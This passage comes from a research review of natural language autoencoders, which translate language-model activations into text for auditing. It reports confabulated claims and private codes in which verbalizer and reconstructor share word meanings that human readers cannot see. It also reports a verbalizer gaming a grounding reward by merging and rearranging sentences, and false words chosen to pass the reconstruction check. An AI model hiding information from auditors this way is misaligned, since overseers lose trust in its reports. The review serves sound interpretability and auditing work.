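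During reinforcement learning, a penalty keeps the verbalizer close to the way it wrote after the warm start. At each position it compares the verbalizer's current probability p for every possible next token with the probability q that the warm-started version would give:

D = Σ p × log(p/q)

D is zero if the two versions agree. If a meaningless symbol's probability rises from 0.001 to 0.5, that symbol alone adds 0.5 × log 500, or about 3.1, to D. Bazzani and Mossing multiply D by 0.01 before counting it against the verbalizer. The penalty therefore discourages strange text, but a large enough gain in reconstruction could still outweigh it.

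Reinforcement learning removes some of what the verbalizer learns in the warm start. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) reports an experiment in which every warm-start summary ended with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The verbalizer learned to add the sentence, but it disappeared within the first 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Descriptions were limited to 150 tokens, and a sentence that is the same for every activation doesn't help tell activations apart, so more useful words replaced it. Training is much less effective at removing false statements that vary with the text. A warm start on deliberately false summaries still led to an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for the normal one.

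### What a description looks like

The description of Claude's activation after "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" has five paragraphs, which mix supposed quotations with guesses about how the text will continue. The first has the heading "Limerick/poem structure with humorous punchline pattern". The next two describe a collection of silly amateur verse with a heading, "Foolish poetry!", and a request for help with rhymes, neither of which was in the input. The fourth describes a two-line joke in which the second line reveals the animal.

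The last paragraph is about the end of the text, as Claude's instructions for the warm start required. It gives the final word before the line break as "rabbit", although the line ended in "grab it", and suggests continuations such as "He was a hungry rabbit". The verbalizer seems to have presented a word the model was about to write as one it had already read. A reader who knows the input can spot the error, but the description doesn't distinguish statements about earlier text from statements about upcoming text.

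The NLAs for smaller open models usually write three paragraphs, and again the last is about the final token. In one example, the input was a notice about a Korean language event at Cornell, cut off after "raise awareness of". Bazzani and Mossing's verbalizer placed the event at Berkeley and at Loyola in Chicago, but its last paragraph contained "the awareness of" and predicted that Korean culture or language would come next.

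Reconstruction depends mostly on that last paragraph. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* cites an earlier finding that removing it ruins the reconstruction, while removing both of the others hardly affects it. An NLA whose warm start used only the last paragraph of each summary reached an FVE of 0.67, close to the full version's 0.70. An NLA can therefore have a high FVE even if its first two paragraphs say little of value about the wider context, which is often what a reader most wants to understand.

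### How the scores move during training

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' finished NLAs reach an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. Each doubling of the number of training steps raises the score by about the same amount. For Gemma-3-27B, raising the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on sixteen H100 processors.

Other researchers have reproduced these scores. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) reached about 0.75 on three open models in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*. *Qwen3.6-27B Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA)*, by the developer ceselder, reports a rise from 0.53 to about 0.78 in 800 steps for the newer Qwen3.6-27B.

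Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used five sets of questions with known answers to test whether the descriptions also became more informative. Scores improved on all five for each of the three Claude models, but some of the gains were small. On classification questions, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%, so most of its ability on these questions came from the warm start, before any training by reconstruction. The researchers suggest that the missing information may be absent from the chosen activation or hard to put into words, or that the test may be noisy. They also note that a language model with the original text would do well on all five sets, so the scores measure progress during training, not an advantage over reading the input.

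Lek and colleagues used a stricter test, with pairs of closely related texts that have different answers. For example, "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book" share a topic and all their words, so a description that mentions only the lending of a book doesn't reveal who lent it. A judge answered using the right description, then using the description of the related text. After the warm start, the right description made the correct answer roughly two to three times as probable as the other did. Within a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning, this ratio rose to between three and eleven. Reconstruction can teach a verbalizer to include details that distinguish one activation from another, even if broad classification scores barely change.

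More training doesn't always help. Bazzani and Mossing followed twelve training runs on Qwen3-8B. In the first 100 steps, scores rose sharply on every test. After that, the descriptions got better at revealing a secret word or a concept that the researchers had injected, but worse at showing how the model had solved a mathematics problem or when a passage's author had lived, even though reconstruction was still improving. This is probably because space in a description is limited, so information that helps reconstruction more displaces information that helps it less.

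Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found something similar when they fine-tuned verbalizers from several stages of training to answer questions, as an oracle does. All of them beat an ordinary copy of Claude with the same fine-tuning, but the one trained only with the warm start sometimes beat those trained with reinforcement learning. The verbalizers' writing also got steadily worse during training, as expected when nothing rewards good prose.

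### A private code or a copy of the input

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had expected that training might go wrong in two ways. The verbalizer and reconstructor might develop a code that is meaningless to people but easy for the reconstructor to decode. Or the verbalizer might copy out the input, and a reconstructor built from the same model could easily compute the activation from it.

The warm start and the penalty both discourage a private code. To check for one, the researchers reworded descriptions, shuffled their paragraphs or translated them into French before giving them to the reconstructor. These changes should destroy a code that depends on odd word choices or paragraph order. The FVE fell only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. Shortening a description to two or three sentences or removing its contradictions lowered the FVE substantially, but those changes also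 remove information.

These tests would miss a consistent swap of words, like the one between "cat" and "dog" in the first section, because translation into French would preserve it. Denamganaï instead compared the original reconstructor with a reconstructor from another family of NLAs, which had never trained with the same verbalizer. If the verbalizer used a private code, the original reconstructor should do better with its descriptions. It showed no sign of an advantage for Qwen2.5-7B, but it did do better in some of the tests for Gemma-3-12B. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that enough training would probably produce a private code.

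In their set-up, the verbalizer cannot copy the whole input, because a description has fewer than 500 tokens and the activations come from longer texts. It sometimes quotes whole sentences, however, and the length limit is a weaker safeguard than it seems, because an activation depends heavily on the words just before it. Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor on only the last twelve tokens of the input, and it reached an FVE of 0.64.

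Bazzani and Mossing had reason to try this because one of their experimental verbalizers copied heavily from the text. It received the activations from twelve consecutive positions, and its descriptions contained exact copies averaging 11.2 tokens in length. Its FVE was about 0.8, so copying could have accounted for much of its success. The ordinary version, which receives one activation, copied runs averaging only 2.8 tokens. Copying did not noticeably harm the first verbalizer's results on the other tests, and Bazzani and Mossing do not consider it a major problem at present. The comparison is still useful for interpreting any FVE, because a verbalizer may be able to score 0.64 just by repeating the end of the input.

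### Chalnev's version and the comparison with probes

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that Slava Chalnev independently developed a closely related method, and they credit Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt with proposing a similar design in 2023. Chalnev's *cycle-consistent activation oracles* are named for the requirement that converting an activation to text and back should produce something close to the original activation. The warm start trains the model to answer questions about instructions and predict surrounding words, as with other oracles, instead of using Claude's summaries. The model is then trained with reinforcement learning on the round trip.

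Chalnev found that, in the middle layer of Qwen3-8B, 95.7% of reconstructed activations were closest to the correct original out of 1,000. The descriptions were less impressive. One description of a word problem about Alice giving apples to Bob kept the structure of the situation but had Sarah giving away marbles.

Chalnev also trained a probe for each of six yes/no properties and compared it with GPT-5 answering the same question from the description. The table gives the accuracy for activations at the last token. Guessing would score about 50%.

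| Property | Probe | Description |
|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative sentiment | 88.5% | 72.5% |
| Gender of the person described | 81.0% | 61.3% |
| Sports news or other news | 94.2% | 91.5% |
| Past or other tense | 97.5% | 94.5% |
| Singular or plural | 96.2% | 88.5% |
| Language of the text | 99.5% | 50.7% |

The probe did better in every comparison. The descriptions came close to it on topic and tense but failed completely on language, apparently because the training text was all English. Adding other languages to the training text raised the language score to 78.5%. The descriptions also lost information about arithmetic. When the model was about to answer a multiplication problem with a two-digit result, a probe could always read the first digit of the answer from the activation, but only 52% of the descriptions contained that digit, and none gave the full answer.

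The comparison favours the probe in one respect, because researchers train it on the question it has to answer, while the verbalizer writes without knowing what anyone will ask. But the main reason to use a verbalizer is that it doesn't need a question in advance. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the verbalizer's descriptions repeatedly referred to Russian well before the answer began. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues doubt that they would have thought to ask the right question. Chalnev's results are good evidence that a probe is the better choice for a property that researchers can already name and find examples of.

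### Changing the input and the reward

Some of the missing information may lie in other layers. Bazzani and Mossing gave a verbalizer the activations from 28 layers, but the reconstructor still had to recover the activations from only one. The descriptions became more sensitive to concepts injected at an earlier layer and did about as well or better on the other tests. But the reward still depends on reconstructing that one layer, so training does little to encourage the verbalizer to mention anything that doesn't help with that.

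Even with a perfect reconstructor, the reward would also fail to credit some informative descriptions. The reconstructor's best answer points in the direction of μ, the average of all the activations that fit the description. Lek and colleagues show that the expected squared distance is then 2 − 2‖μ‖. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down. Without a description, the average is (0, 0) and the expected squared distance is 2. The description "horizontal" halves the possibilities by ruling out up and down, but right and left also average (0, 0), so the expected squared distance is still 2 and the reward does not increase.

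Their alternative, *Flow-NLA*, gives the reconstructor the description and a blurred copy of the activation, and has it remove the blur. If the blurred copy lies halfway between right and up, the word "horizontal" shows that the original pointed right, so it earns a reward. On three open models, Flow-NLA kept substantial gains in usefulness while limiting the growth in unsupported claims and bad writing that Lek and colleagues had seen with the original reward. It still rewards any wording that helps predict the activation, even if the wording is false.

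## Is a description true because the source can be rebuilt from it?

A false description can earn a high reward because the reconstructor only needs it to identify the right activation. Šekrst and Geld developed this observation into a general argument in October 2026. An NLA's score depends on how close the rebuilt activation is to the original. A description can identify that activation and still be false about it, so a high score does not show that the description is true.

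Anyone who knows the name "guinea pig" can pick out the right animal, although it isn't a pig and doesn't come from Guinea. Someone who had never seen one and took the name literally would expect a small African pig.

Šekrst and Geld apply the point to their two-part description from the first section, which names the words "sorry" and "unfortunately" and then adds that the model has chosen to break bad news gently. Suppose the reconstructor can rebuild the activation from the first part alone. Deleting the second part then does not lower the score. Replacing it with a false purpose, such as estimating the reader's social class, changes the score only as far as the new words change the rebuilt activation. If they barely change it, the description scores about the same with the true purpose, the false one or none.

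A description can also be true but leave out what matters. When a model works out the capital of the state that contains Dallas, it represents Texas on the way to answering "Austin". "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both refer to Texas, but only the first shows how Texas came into the calculation. A reconstructor that recovered only Texas would score them equally. Šekrst and Geld admit that this example is idealized, since a real activation at that point holds much more than Texas.

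One objection is that descriptive words do affect the reconstruction. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in descriptions of Claude's activations, the rebuilt activations changed enough to alter Claude's answers. Šekrst and Geld accept this, but reply that the score measures how the words change the rebuilt activation, not whether they are true of the original. They are right, but their argument is weaker in practice. The reconstructor started as a language model that reads ordinary English, so a false statement will often make the reconstruction less accurate and lower the score. Only experiments can show how often false statements don't lower it.

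### Which claims tend to be true

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 split each description from their NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 into claims and check each claim against the text that produced the activation. The text supported 64% of the claims about its theme (for example, that it concerned records of the Joseon dynasty), but only 28% of those that named a person or other entity and 24% of those that gave a detail such as a quotation. Most of the false claims were still related to the text. Haiku sometimes put claims in the wrong category, so these percentages are approximate.

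The researchers also ran the verbalizer on the last ten tokens of each text and counted how often each claim in the final description appeared at the earlier positions. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true, as one would expect if invented details change from one description to the next while the real subject stays the same. But checking for repetition can't catch a mistake that the verbalizer makes every time.

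The researchers also deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting a true claim worsened the reconstruction more on average than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim related to the text worsened it more than deleting an unrelated false one. The pattern was too noisy in individual texts to identify which claims were false.

Šekrst and Geld take this ordering as evidence that the score responds to closeness instead of truth, since a measure of truth would treat all false claims alike. Their reading is possible, but a measure that gave credit for partial truth would produce the same ordering. For example, the false claim that a text mentions the annals of the Joseon dynasty implies that the text is about Joseon Korea, which is true. Their other point is harder to answer. If false claims contribute less to reconstruction, training should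 gradually remove them, but the share of false claims stayed roughly level throughout. The analysis also covered only claims about the input text and none about what Claude was doing with that text, which are the claims an auditor most needs to trust.

The reported rates are worse for open models. Lek and colleagues examined the four NLAs that Anthropic released for these models, using DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the judge. Between 76% and 93% of the claims either contradicted the source text or had no support in it. Because the judge counted unsupported claims as errors, these figures are not directly comparable with Anthropic's. One source text said that Jonn Hart is the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly indicated that the passage gave someone's real name, but the names it listed were Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell.

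The same descriptions were useful enough that a judge who saw only the description could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates in 97% to 99% of cases. A reader may still infer from an invented name that a name is coming, and that is often enough to choose the right continuation.

Lek and colleagues also trained three NLAs with the standard method. In these, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate stayed level. The two teams used different models and different judges, and either difference could explain the disagreement. The trend may also depend on the stage of training. When Bazzani and Mossing tested Qwen3-8B, scores on every test, including the accuracy of claims, improved sharply in the first 100 steps.

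### Starting from false summaries

The researchers who added a sentence about Carthage to every warm-start summary also tried to make their interference harder to remove. They had Claude express a love of Carthage throughout its summaries, for example by likening the momentum of a list to the city's merchant networks. The share of descriptions that mentioned Carthage fell to 9% after 100 steps of reinforcement learning and to 0.6% after 200. Like the added sentence, the metaphors probably disappeared because they took up space that more useful words could fill.

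Falsehoods that vary with the text don't have this disadvantage. For the false warm start, the researchers asked Claude to work out what a model would be attending to and then write something related but untrue. Given an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from fourteenth-century Portuguese fishing villages. Like almost all the false summaries, this one correctly quoted the last word of its excerpt, "wheat".

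The researchers then had Claude Opus 4.8 grade the claims from both NLAs on 1,000 new texts. They called a claim plausible if it was true as far as the text showed.

| Warm start | Plausible claims before reinforcement learning | Plausible claims after | Final FVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal summaries | 21% | 7.6% | 0.70 |
| False summaries | 0.08% | 0.7% | 0.68 |

The normal NLA made plausible claims about ten times as often as the other, but its reconstruction score was only 0.02 higher, so the score barely reflected the difference. The normal NLA's claims also became less truthful during reinforcement learning.

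Two things could explain how a verbalizer reaches 0.68 with descriptions that are almost entirely false. The false descriptions still get the final words right, and those matter most to the reconstruction. The falsehoods may also follow a pattern. If the verbalizer reliably writes about fishing villages when the text is about folk crafts, the reconstructor can learn to treat "fishing villages" as a sign of folk crafts. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and both may be right.

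It used one fairly old and small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and nobody would choose such a warm start in practice. It is still strong evidence for Šekrst and Geld's argument because it produced a working NLA of the kind they had argued was logically possible. The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 shows the mismatch in the other direction. Its FVE was only 0.61, but far more of its claims were true.

### Changing one claim at a time

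A score for a whole description can hide large differences between its claims. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (July 2026), Hiskias Dingeto therefore audited 1,517 specific claims from Anthropic's released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The audit counts a claim as grounded if altering the claim makes the reconstruction worse.

For each claim, a language model rewrites the description z so that only this claim changes, which gives a second description z′. The reconstructor reads both. If r is the reconstruction score, which here runs from 0 at chance to 1 for a perfect match in direction, the grounding of the claim is

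Δ = r(z) − r(z′)

Suppose a description scores 0.84 and the same description with a different city scores 0.83. The drop is 0.01, so the reconstruction hardly depends on the city. Dingeto's main threshold for calling a claim grounded was a drop of 0.05.

The edits have to be precise. One language model that Dingeto tried made valid edits only 68.4% of the time. It often rewrote the surrounding words, and these extra changes made grounding look about seven times as common as it was. Dingeto used another model, whose edits were valid 99.3% of the time.

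The descriptions scored 0.84 on average, but only 2.1% of the specific claims were grounded (4.2% with a threshold of 0.02 and 1.6% with a threshold of 0.10). Dingeto calls the result a lower bound because the test is not very sensitive. In a control where the activation was known to encode a certain topic, the reconstruction score identified that topic only 28% of the time. The test can probably also miss a grounded claim if the rest of the description repeats its content, because the reconstructor can still use the repeated content.

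Most of the missing details seem never to have been in the activation. After correction for chance, simple probes recovered about 6% of specific facts from a single position, compared with about 18% for the general subject. The verbalizer was trained on summaries full of specific details, so it writes such details whether or not the activation contains them.

Dingeto also altered whole descriptions, which extends the rewriting tests in the previous section.

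| Change to the description | Share of the score that remained |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 89% |
| Replace words with synonyms | 83% |
| Mask function words, such as "the" and "of" | 85% |
| Shuffle the words | 37% |
| Mask content words | 4% |

The first two changes lower the reconstruction score only slightly, as did Anthropic's paraphrases and French translations. The last row shows that the reconstruction depends on the content words as a group, even though changing any single claim usually makes little difference. Dingeto concludes that the score depends on the description's general meaning.

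A false word can also be chosen so that it lowers the reconstruction score only slightly. On a small model, Pythia-160M, Dingeto replaced a true word in a description with a word that did not occur in the text. A random replacement lowered the score by 0.173. When Dingeto searched the candidates for the one that kept the score highest, the drop was only 0.022. Someone trying to get a false claim through the reconstruction test could therefore avoid about 87% of the drop in score.

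### Private codes made of ordinary words

With real text, it is hard to know exactly what an activation contains. Dingeto avoided this problem by training small networks from scratch on 120,000 artificial stories. Each story places a named character somewhere with an object, then gives an activity and an ending. Dingeto took the activation just before the activity. It can therefore hold the name, place and object, but the network has not yet processed the activity or ending.

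In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass, and later she juggles and finds a bead. An NLA trained in the usual way wrote a description of it that scored 0.94.

| Part of the story | Truth | Verbalizer's claim | Drop in score when altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| Place | forest | market | 0.10 |
| Object | compass | mirror | 0.11 |
| Activity, not yet read | juggle | paint | 0.14 |
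| Ending, not yet read | bead | shell | 0.00 |

The reconstruction relied on three false words and hardly at all on the true one. Changing "paint" did the most damage, even though the activation contained nothing about the activity, so the reconstructor must have been using the word to infer something else about the activation. Dingeto calls such wording a *private code*, because the verbalizer and reconstructor have come to share a use of the word that an English reader doesn't know. Nothing in their training discourages this. If the verbalizer writes "market" for certain activations, the reconstructor learns what tends to accompany "market", and the verbalizer then earns a reward for continuing to write it.

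An independent reconstructor can expose the code. Dingeto trained one on descriptions that did not come from the original pair, so it could not learn that pair's conventions, and repeated the audit. In the parts of the stories that carried codes, the share of grounded claims fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True claims stayed grounded, whereas a reconstructor that was simply worse at its job would have lost those too.

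Codes appeared in all five runs of ordinary training, across two kinds of story. Tests that rewrite the description would probably miss these codes, just as they would miss a consistent swap of words, because a French translation would still place Mia at a market.

It is much less clear that NLAs for real models use such codes. The artificial stories have a tiny vocabulary and a fixed template, which makes a convention easy to learn. Denamganaï's similar comparison of reconstructors, described in the previous section, found no sign of a code for Qwen2.5-7B but some sign of one for Gemma-3-12B. Dingeto also attributes the poor result for Qwen2.5-7B to details missing from the activation.

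### Reading with more caution

The easiest response is to leave the NLA as it is and read for recurring themes, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise. By their own figures, the claims a reader relies on are then true nearly two thirds of the time, instead of about a quarter. But the reader has to set aside names, numbers and quotations, which would often be the most useful evidence in an audit.

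Šekrst and Geld object that the advice works best where people need it least, such as when a verbalizer describes the subject of a text that anyone can look at. When it describes a hidden aim, the auditor usually has no record of the model's real aims to compare the description with. They propose that a report should separate the part of a description that identifies the state from the part about what the state does, and mark the second part as a hypothesis until it passes a test that changes the state and observes the model. A later section covers such tests.

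They also want researchers to publish the error rate for claims that can be checked and assume that the rate for other claims is at least as high. This is a sensible precaution, but as they acknowledge, nothing guarantees that a verbalizer errs equally often on both kinds of claim.

Generating more descriptions and keeping the most truthful one does not help much. Dingeto had a judge choose the best of five, and the share of false claims fell only from 74.7% to 68.8%, because the five rarely included an accurate description.

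### Rewarding claims that can be checked

If reconstruction does not reward truth, researchers can add a reward that does. Bazzani and Mossing took NLAs that had completed 500 steps of reinforcement learning and trained them for another 50 with Claude Opus 4.8 as a fact-checker. Claude saw the text that led up to the activation and four ways in which the source model might continue it. It gave each description a score s from 1 to 9 for the accuracy of its claims, and the researchers added

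0.0213 × (s − 5)/4

to the reconstruction reward. A description with the top score gained 0.0213, one with the lowest score lost the same amount, and a 5 changed nothing. The number looks small, but they chose it so that fact-checking accounted for about half of the variation in reward.

Accuracy improved substantially on claims that could be checked against the text, but the verbalizers became worse at mentioning concepts injected into the source model's activations. Bazzani and Mossing saw no other meaningful loss.

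They kept this phase short because, when they had earlier applied fact-checking throughout training, the verbalizer made fewer false claims mainly by saying less. The original verbalizer had named the wrong universities for the Korean language event in the previous section. The fact-checked one described an academic event in a "likely university setting", which is true but could describe thousands of events. After the short phase, descriptions were only slightly vaguer.

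A more basic limitation is that the judge compares the description with the text and never looks at the activation. A verbalizer can earn the reward by guessing well about the text, even if the source model represented nothing of the kind at that point. Claims about the model's inner state, which are the ones that worry Šekrst and Geld, don't affect the reward because the judge cannot check them. So this repair improves only the claims that a reader could already have checked.

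Directly rewarding verbalizers for grounded claims, meaning claims on which the reconstruction depends, worked less well. Dingeto tried two ways of training them to make more such claims. Both improved the measure used as the reward, but a separate audit of individual claims showed no gain, with 2.5% and 2.0% of claims grounded compared with 2.1% before training. The verbalizers had learned to merge and rearrange sentences so that more of them counted as grounded. Even if the training had produced more grounded claims, they would not necessarily have been true, because the reconstruction can also depend on a private code.

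### A richer reconstruction reward

Flow-NLA, in which the reconstructor uses the description to remove blur from an activation, adds no fact-checking. Lek and colleagues still found that its descriptions contained fewer unsupported claims than the standard method's on all three models they trained. The table compares the finished NLAs. The last two columns show how accurately a judge used the descriptions to answer questions about the source text, such as its topic or tense.

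| Source model | Unsupported claims, standard | Unsupported claims, Flow-NLA | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 84.2% | 83.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 77.5% | 78.4% |

The writing also had fewer defects, with 0.75 to 0.99 per description compared with 1.38 to 1.63. The descriptions carried about as much information about the source text, but for two of the three models they were slightly worse at showing whether the source model would answer a request, refuse it or ask for clarification.

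This is a real improvement for a method that never uses the text, but most claims were still unsupported. Much of the benefit comes from preventing the increase that standard training causes, which was as large as 11 percentage points. With the new method, the share of unsupported claims stayed near or below its level after the warm start. Lek and colleagues caution that they can't attribute the whole effect to the new reward because they didn't run all the models the same way.

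### Training the source to be readable

The remaining repair changes the source model itself. Dingeto's method, *RECAP*, attaches simple classifiers to the source while it is training. Each has to read some chosen content from the activations, such as whether a particular word has appeared recently. The source then learns to reduce the sum

ordinary prediction loss + w × classifier loss

where the weight w sets how much the readable content matters. The source still learns to predict text, but it also learns to keep the chosen content in a form that a simple classifier can find.

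This removed the problem in the artificial stories. New NLAs, trained in the usual way on the altered sources, almost always gave the correct name, place and object, and no private codes appeared. For the story about Mia, the verbalizer now named the forest and the compass, and altering either lowered the score by more than 0.3. It still invented an acorn as the ending, but the reconstruction did not depend on it.

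The results were weaker for Pythia-160M, a small but real language model. With 64 chosen words, 44% to 46% of the words the verbalizer stated were in the text, compared with about 6% for an ordinary version of the model. A newly trained probe did much better. Given one true and one false claim from the verbalizer, it ranked the true one higher 96% of the time, compared with 82% on the ordinary model. Even against the carefully chosen false words that lowered the reconstruction score by only 0.022, it did so 95% of the time, while the probe on the ordinary model did no better than chance. An auditor with such a model would do better to let the verbalizer suggest claims and use the probe to check them.

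Dingeto measured the increase in a language model's prediction loss in *nats*. An increase of 0.01 nats means that the model gives the correct next token about 1% less probability on average. With 64 chosen words, the increase was about 0.01 nats, too small to distinguish from zero. With 512 words, it was between 0.14 and 0.20 nats, or about 13% to 18% less probability.

The readability also depends on continued use of the classifiers. When Dingeto kept training the model without them, most of the advantage disappeared within 250 steps. Applying them at every tenth step preserved most of it.

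RECAP protects only content that someone chose in advance. For words outside the list, the probe did no better on the altered model than on the ordinary one. Having to choose the content in advance removes the verbalizer's main advantage over a probe. Auditors also can't use the method on a finished model that they cannot retrain. The method establishes only that the activation stores the chosen content. When Dingeto altered that content inside the model, the model's behaviour barely changed.

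## Does the translation report what the source knows or what the interpreter knows?

A claim can be true of the source even when the interpreter supplied it. Suppose a source model reads "Paella is a characteristic", and a verbalizer reports from the source's activations that the dish comes from Spain. The source may have connected paella with Spain. But the verbalizer is a language model too, so it could have given the same answer by picking up only the word "paella" and adding Spain from its own knowledge.

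*Privileged information* is information about the source that cannot be obtained from its inputs and outputs alone. An auditor usually has the source's input text and can ask the source questions, so a verbalizer that adds nothing to these is slower than reading the prompt and no more informative.

The basic check is an *input-only control*, in which the interpreter gets the same question and the source's input text but no activations. If it does as well as the verbalizer, the test provides no evidence of privileged information.

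### Answering without the activations

Li and colleagues ran this control on their six kinds of factual question, about currencies, foods, athletes' positions, athletes' sports, products and constellations. They compared it with patching, which inserts a single activation, and with a verbalizer that was trained on the *LatentQA* data and received every token's activations. The source, the interpreter and the control were versions of the same model. The table gives the average share of correct answers.

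| Model | Text only | Trained verbalizer | Patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| Ministral | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.27 |

The results varied somewhat by task. With Llama3, the trained verbalizer scored higher than the control on athletes' sports (0.84 against 0.76) but lower on the origins of foods (0.45 against 0.58). Patching was unstable. Its average rose from 0.38 to 0.49 when the researchers ran the same experiment with the computations in a different order, but it was still well below the control.

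Earlier researchers used these questions as evidence for verbalization, but the questions can't separate the source's knowledge from the interpreter's. The scores therefore don't show that the verbalizer failed to use what the source knew.

Li and colleagues then tested how well a verbalizer could perform by recovering the input text. They trained a copy of Llama3 to write out a passage from its activations. Given the activations of every token, the copy reproduced the passage almost word for word, scoring 95 out of 100 for overlap with the original wording. Given only one activation, it usually wrote the right kind of sentence with the wrong details. For example, it reconstructed "the sister of Percy Snow and Eric Snow" as "the sister of Michael Swan and Joe Swan".

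The researchers gave the recovered text to an ordinary Llama3 that never received any activations. It again averaged 0.64 with text recovered from all the activations, and about 0.3 with text recovered from single activations. Patching restricted to one layer, as the text recovery was, averaged only about 0.1. Recovering the text and answering from general knowledge would therefore be enough to get the verbalizers' scores, although this doesn't prove that the verbalizers worked that way.

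### People who do not exist

A better test needs facts that the source was trained on and the interpreter wasn't. Li and colleagues made up 72 people, each with a country and a favourite food, drink, kind of music, sport and board game. They fine-tuned a source model on 500 biographies and interviews about each person. They then gave the source only the words "My name is" and the person's name, and an interpreter that had not been trained on the biographies used the source's activations to answer questions.

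There were three versions of the data. The table shows how often each method gave the right country when Llama3 was the source.

| Version | Example | Text only | Patching | Trained verbalizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes fit the name | Mohammad Aziz, Pakistan, cricket | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.72 |
| Attributes shuffled | Mohammad Aziz, France, skiing | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Everything made up | Gravos Brixuna, Veloria, zephyrball | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

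The verbalizer was guessing nationalities from names, regardless of what the source had learned. When the source had learned shuffled attributes, the verbalizer was right only 3% of the time. Li and colleagues found that 94% of its readings of that source matched the original, unshuffled countries. The top row alone would look like good evidence of privileged information, since the verbalizer was right twice as often as the control.

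The control did badly in the top row partly because of how the researchers scored it. An answer counted only if it appeared within 20 tokens, and the untrained model often refused or ran past the limit, while the verbalizer had learned to answer briefly. A weak control can make guesswork look like privileged information, and the gap was even more misleading with Ministral, where the verbalizer scored 1.00 and the control 0.03.

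Patching did better on shuffled sports (0.24) and board games (0.27), but it again had an attempt at every layer. An ordinary Llama3 with the same number of attempts and no activations scored 0.19 on both.

One objection is that the activations may not have contained the answers. The source had learned some of the made-up facts, because it gave the right country 86% of the time when given prompts such as "Gravos Brixuna is from". But a model that has read only "My name is Gravos Brixuna" is unlikely to have recalled his favourite board game. In a larger made-up dataset with at most ten possible answers to each question, probes trained on the activations were right only 18% to 38% of the time.

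The made-up version also requires the verbalizer to produce a word it has never seen, such as "zephyrball". A verbalizer could fail at this even if it could read facts about familiar things. The shuffled version is therefore the fairer test, because France and skiing are familiar to any interpreter.

Li and colleagues also reversed the arrangement, teaching the made-up world to the interpreter and using an ordinary Llama3 as the source. A faithful verbalizer should have scored zero, since the source had no information about these people. The trained verbalizer gave the "right" country 12% of the time and the "right" food 45% of the time, and patching scored 24% and 38%. With so few possible answers, some of these were probably right by chance, but they are still confabulations because the source had never learned them.

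### Secrets that the text does not contain

Karvonen and colleagues repeated the shuffled test with their more broadly trained oracles. The original data were not public, so they made their own version with 100 people. On the open models, accuracy was about 5% for an untrained interpreter and about 14% for the full oracle. With Claude Haiku 3.5 as both source and interpreter, it reached 35%. An interpreter cannot infer shuffled attributes from a person's name, so some of the facts probably came from the source.

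They offer two reasons why the scores might still be low. The knowledge may have been fragile, because their fine-tuned models answered more than 80% of open questions about the people correctly but did little better than chance on yes/no questions about the same facts. They also had too few examples of each attribute to train a probe, so they could not measure how much information there was to find.

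The Taboo models, each trained to hint at a secret word without saying it, give stronger evidence. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test in which three such copies of one base model read the same user message. A verbalizer trained only on the base model described their activations, and it named each copy's own secret word at 12% to 25% of the positions in the shared text. A verbalizer that only recovered the text would have given the same answer for all three copies, so the differences must have come from the activations.

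Keeping the text fixed and changing the source is a much cleaner test than asking about currencies, because the interpreter still has its general knowledge but can't use it to tell the three cases apart.

### Reading the difference between two models

In their test for hidden goals, Karvonen and colleagues had an oracle describe the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original model's. If the two activations are (0.8, −0.3, 0.9) and (0.8, −0.3, 0.5), the difference is (0, 0, 0.4). Everything the two models have in common cancels out, including most of what they represent about the text.

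An NLA trains on whole activations, so it might not produce sensible text for the difference between two activations. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* tested this with analogies, using NLAs for four open models. The researchers took the activation for "king", subtracted the one for "man", added the one for "woman" and checked whether the description mentioned "queen". Across about 30,000 combinations, descriptions included the expected word 80% to 87% of the time and almost never included the subtracted word. Familiar analogies are easy to guess from the added words, but descriptions that mentioned neither added word included the answer even more often, in 91% to 95% of cases.

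The researchers then subtracted the original models' activations from those of 20 Taboo copies of each model, using prompts unrelated to the secrets. The descriptions revealed most of the secret words. They were most revealing at positions before the user's message, where the copy had processed only standard formatting and an instruction to be a helpful assistant.

They also counted how often the descriptions of each copy mentioned the other copies' words. Suppose descriptions of the "moon" copy mention the moon 20% of the time and descriptions of the other copies do so 1% of the time. The difference of 19 percentage points is evidence about the moon copy. If "book" appears 40% of the time for its own copy and 38% for the others, the verbalizer uses the word often whichever copy it describes. These percentages are invented, but this did happen with "book" and, to a lesser extent, "song".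 For most of the other words, the mentions were specific to the right copy.

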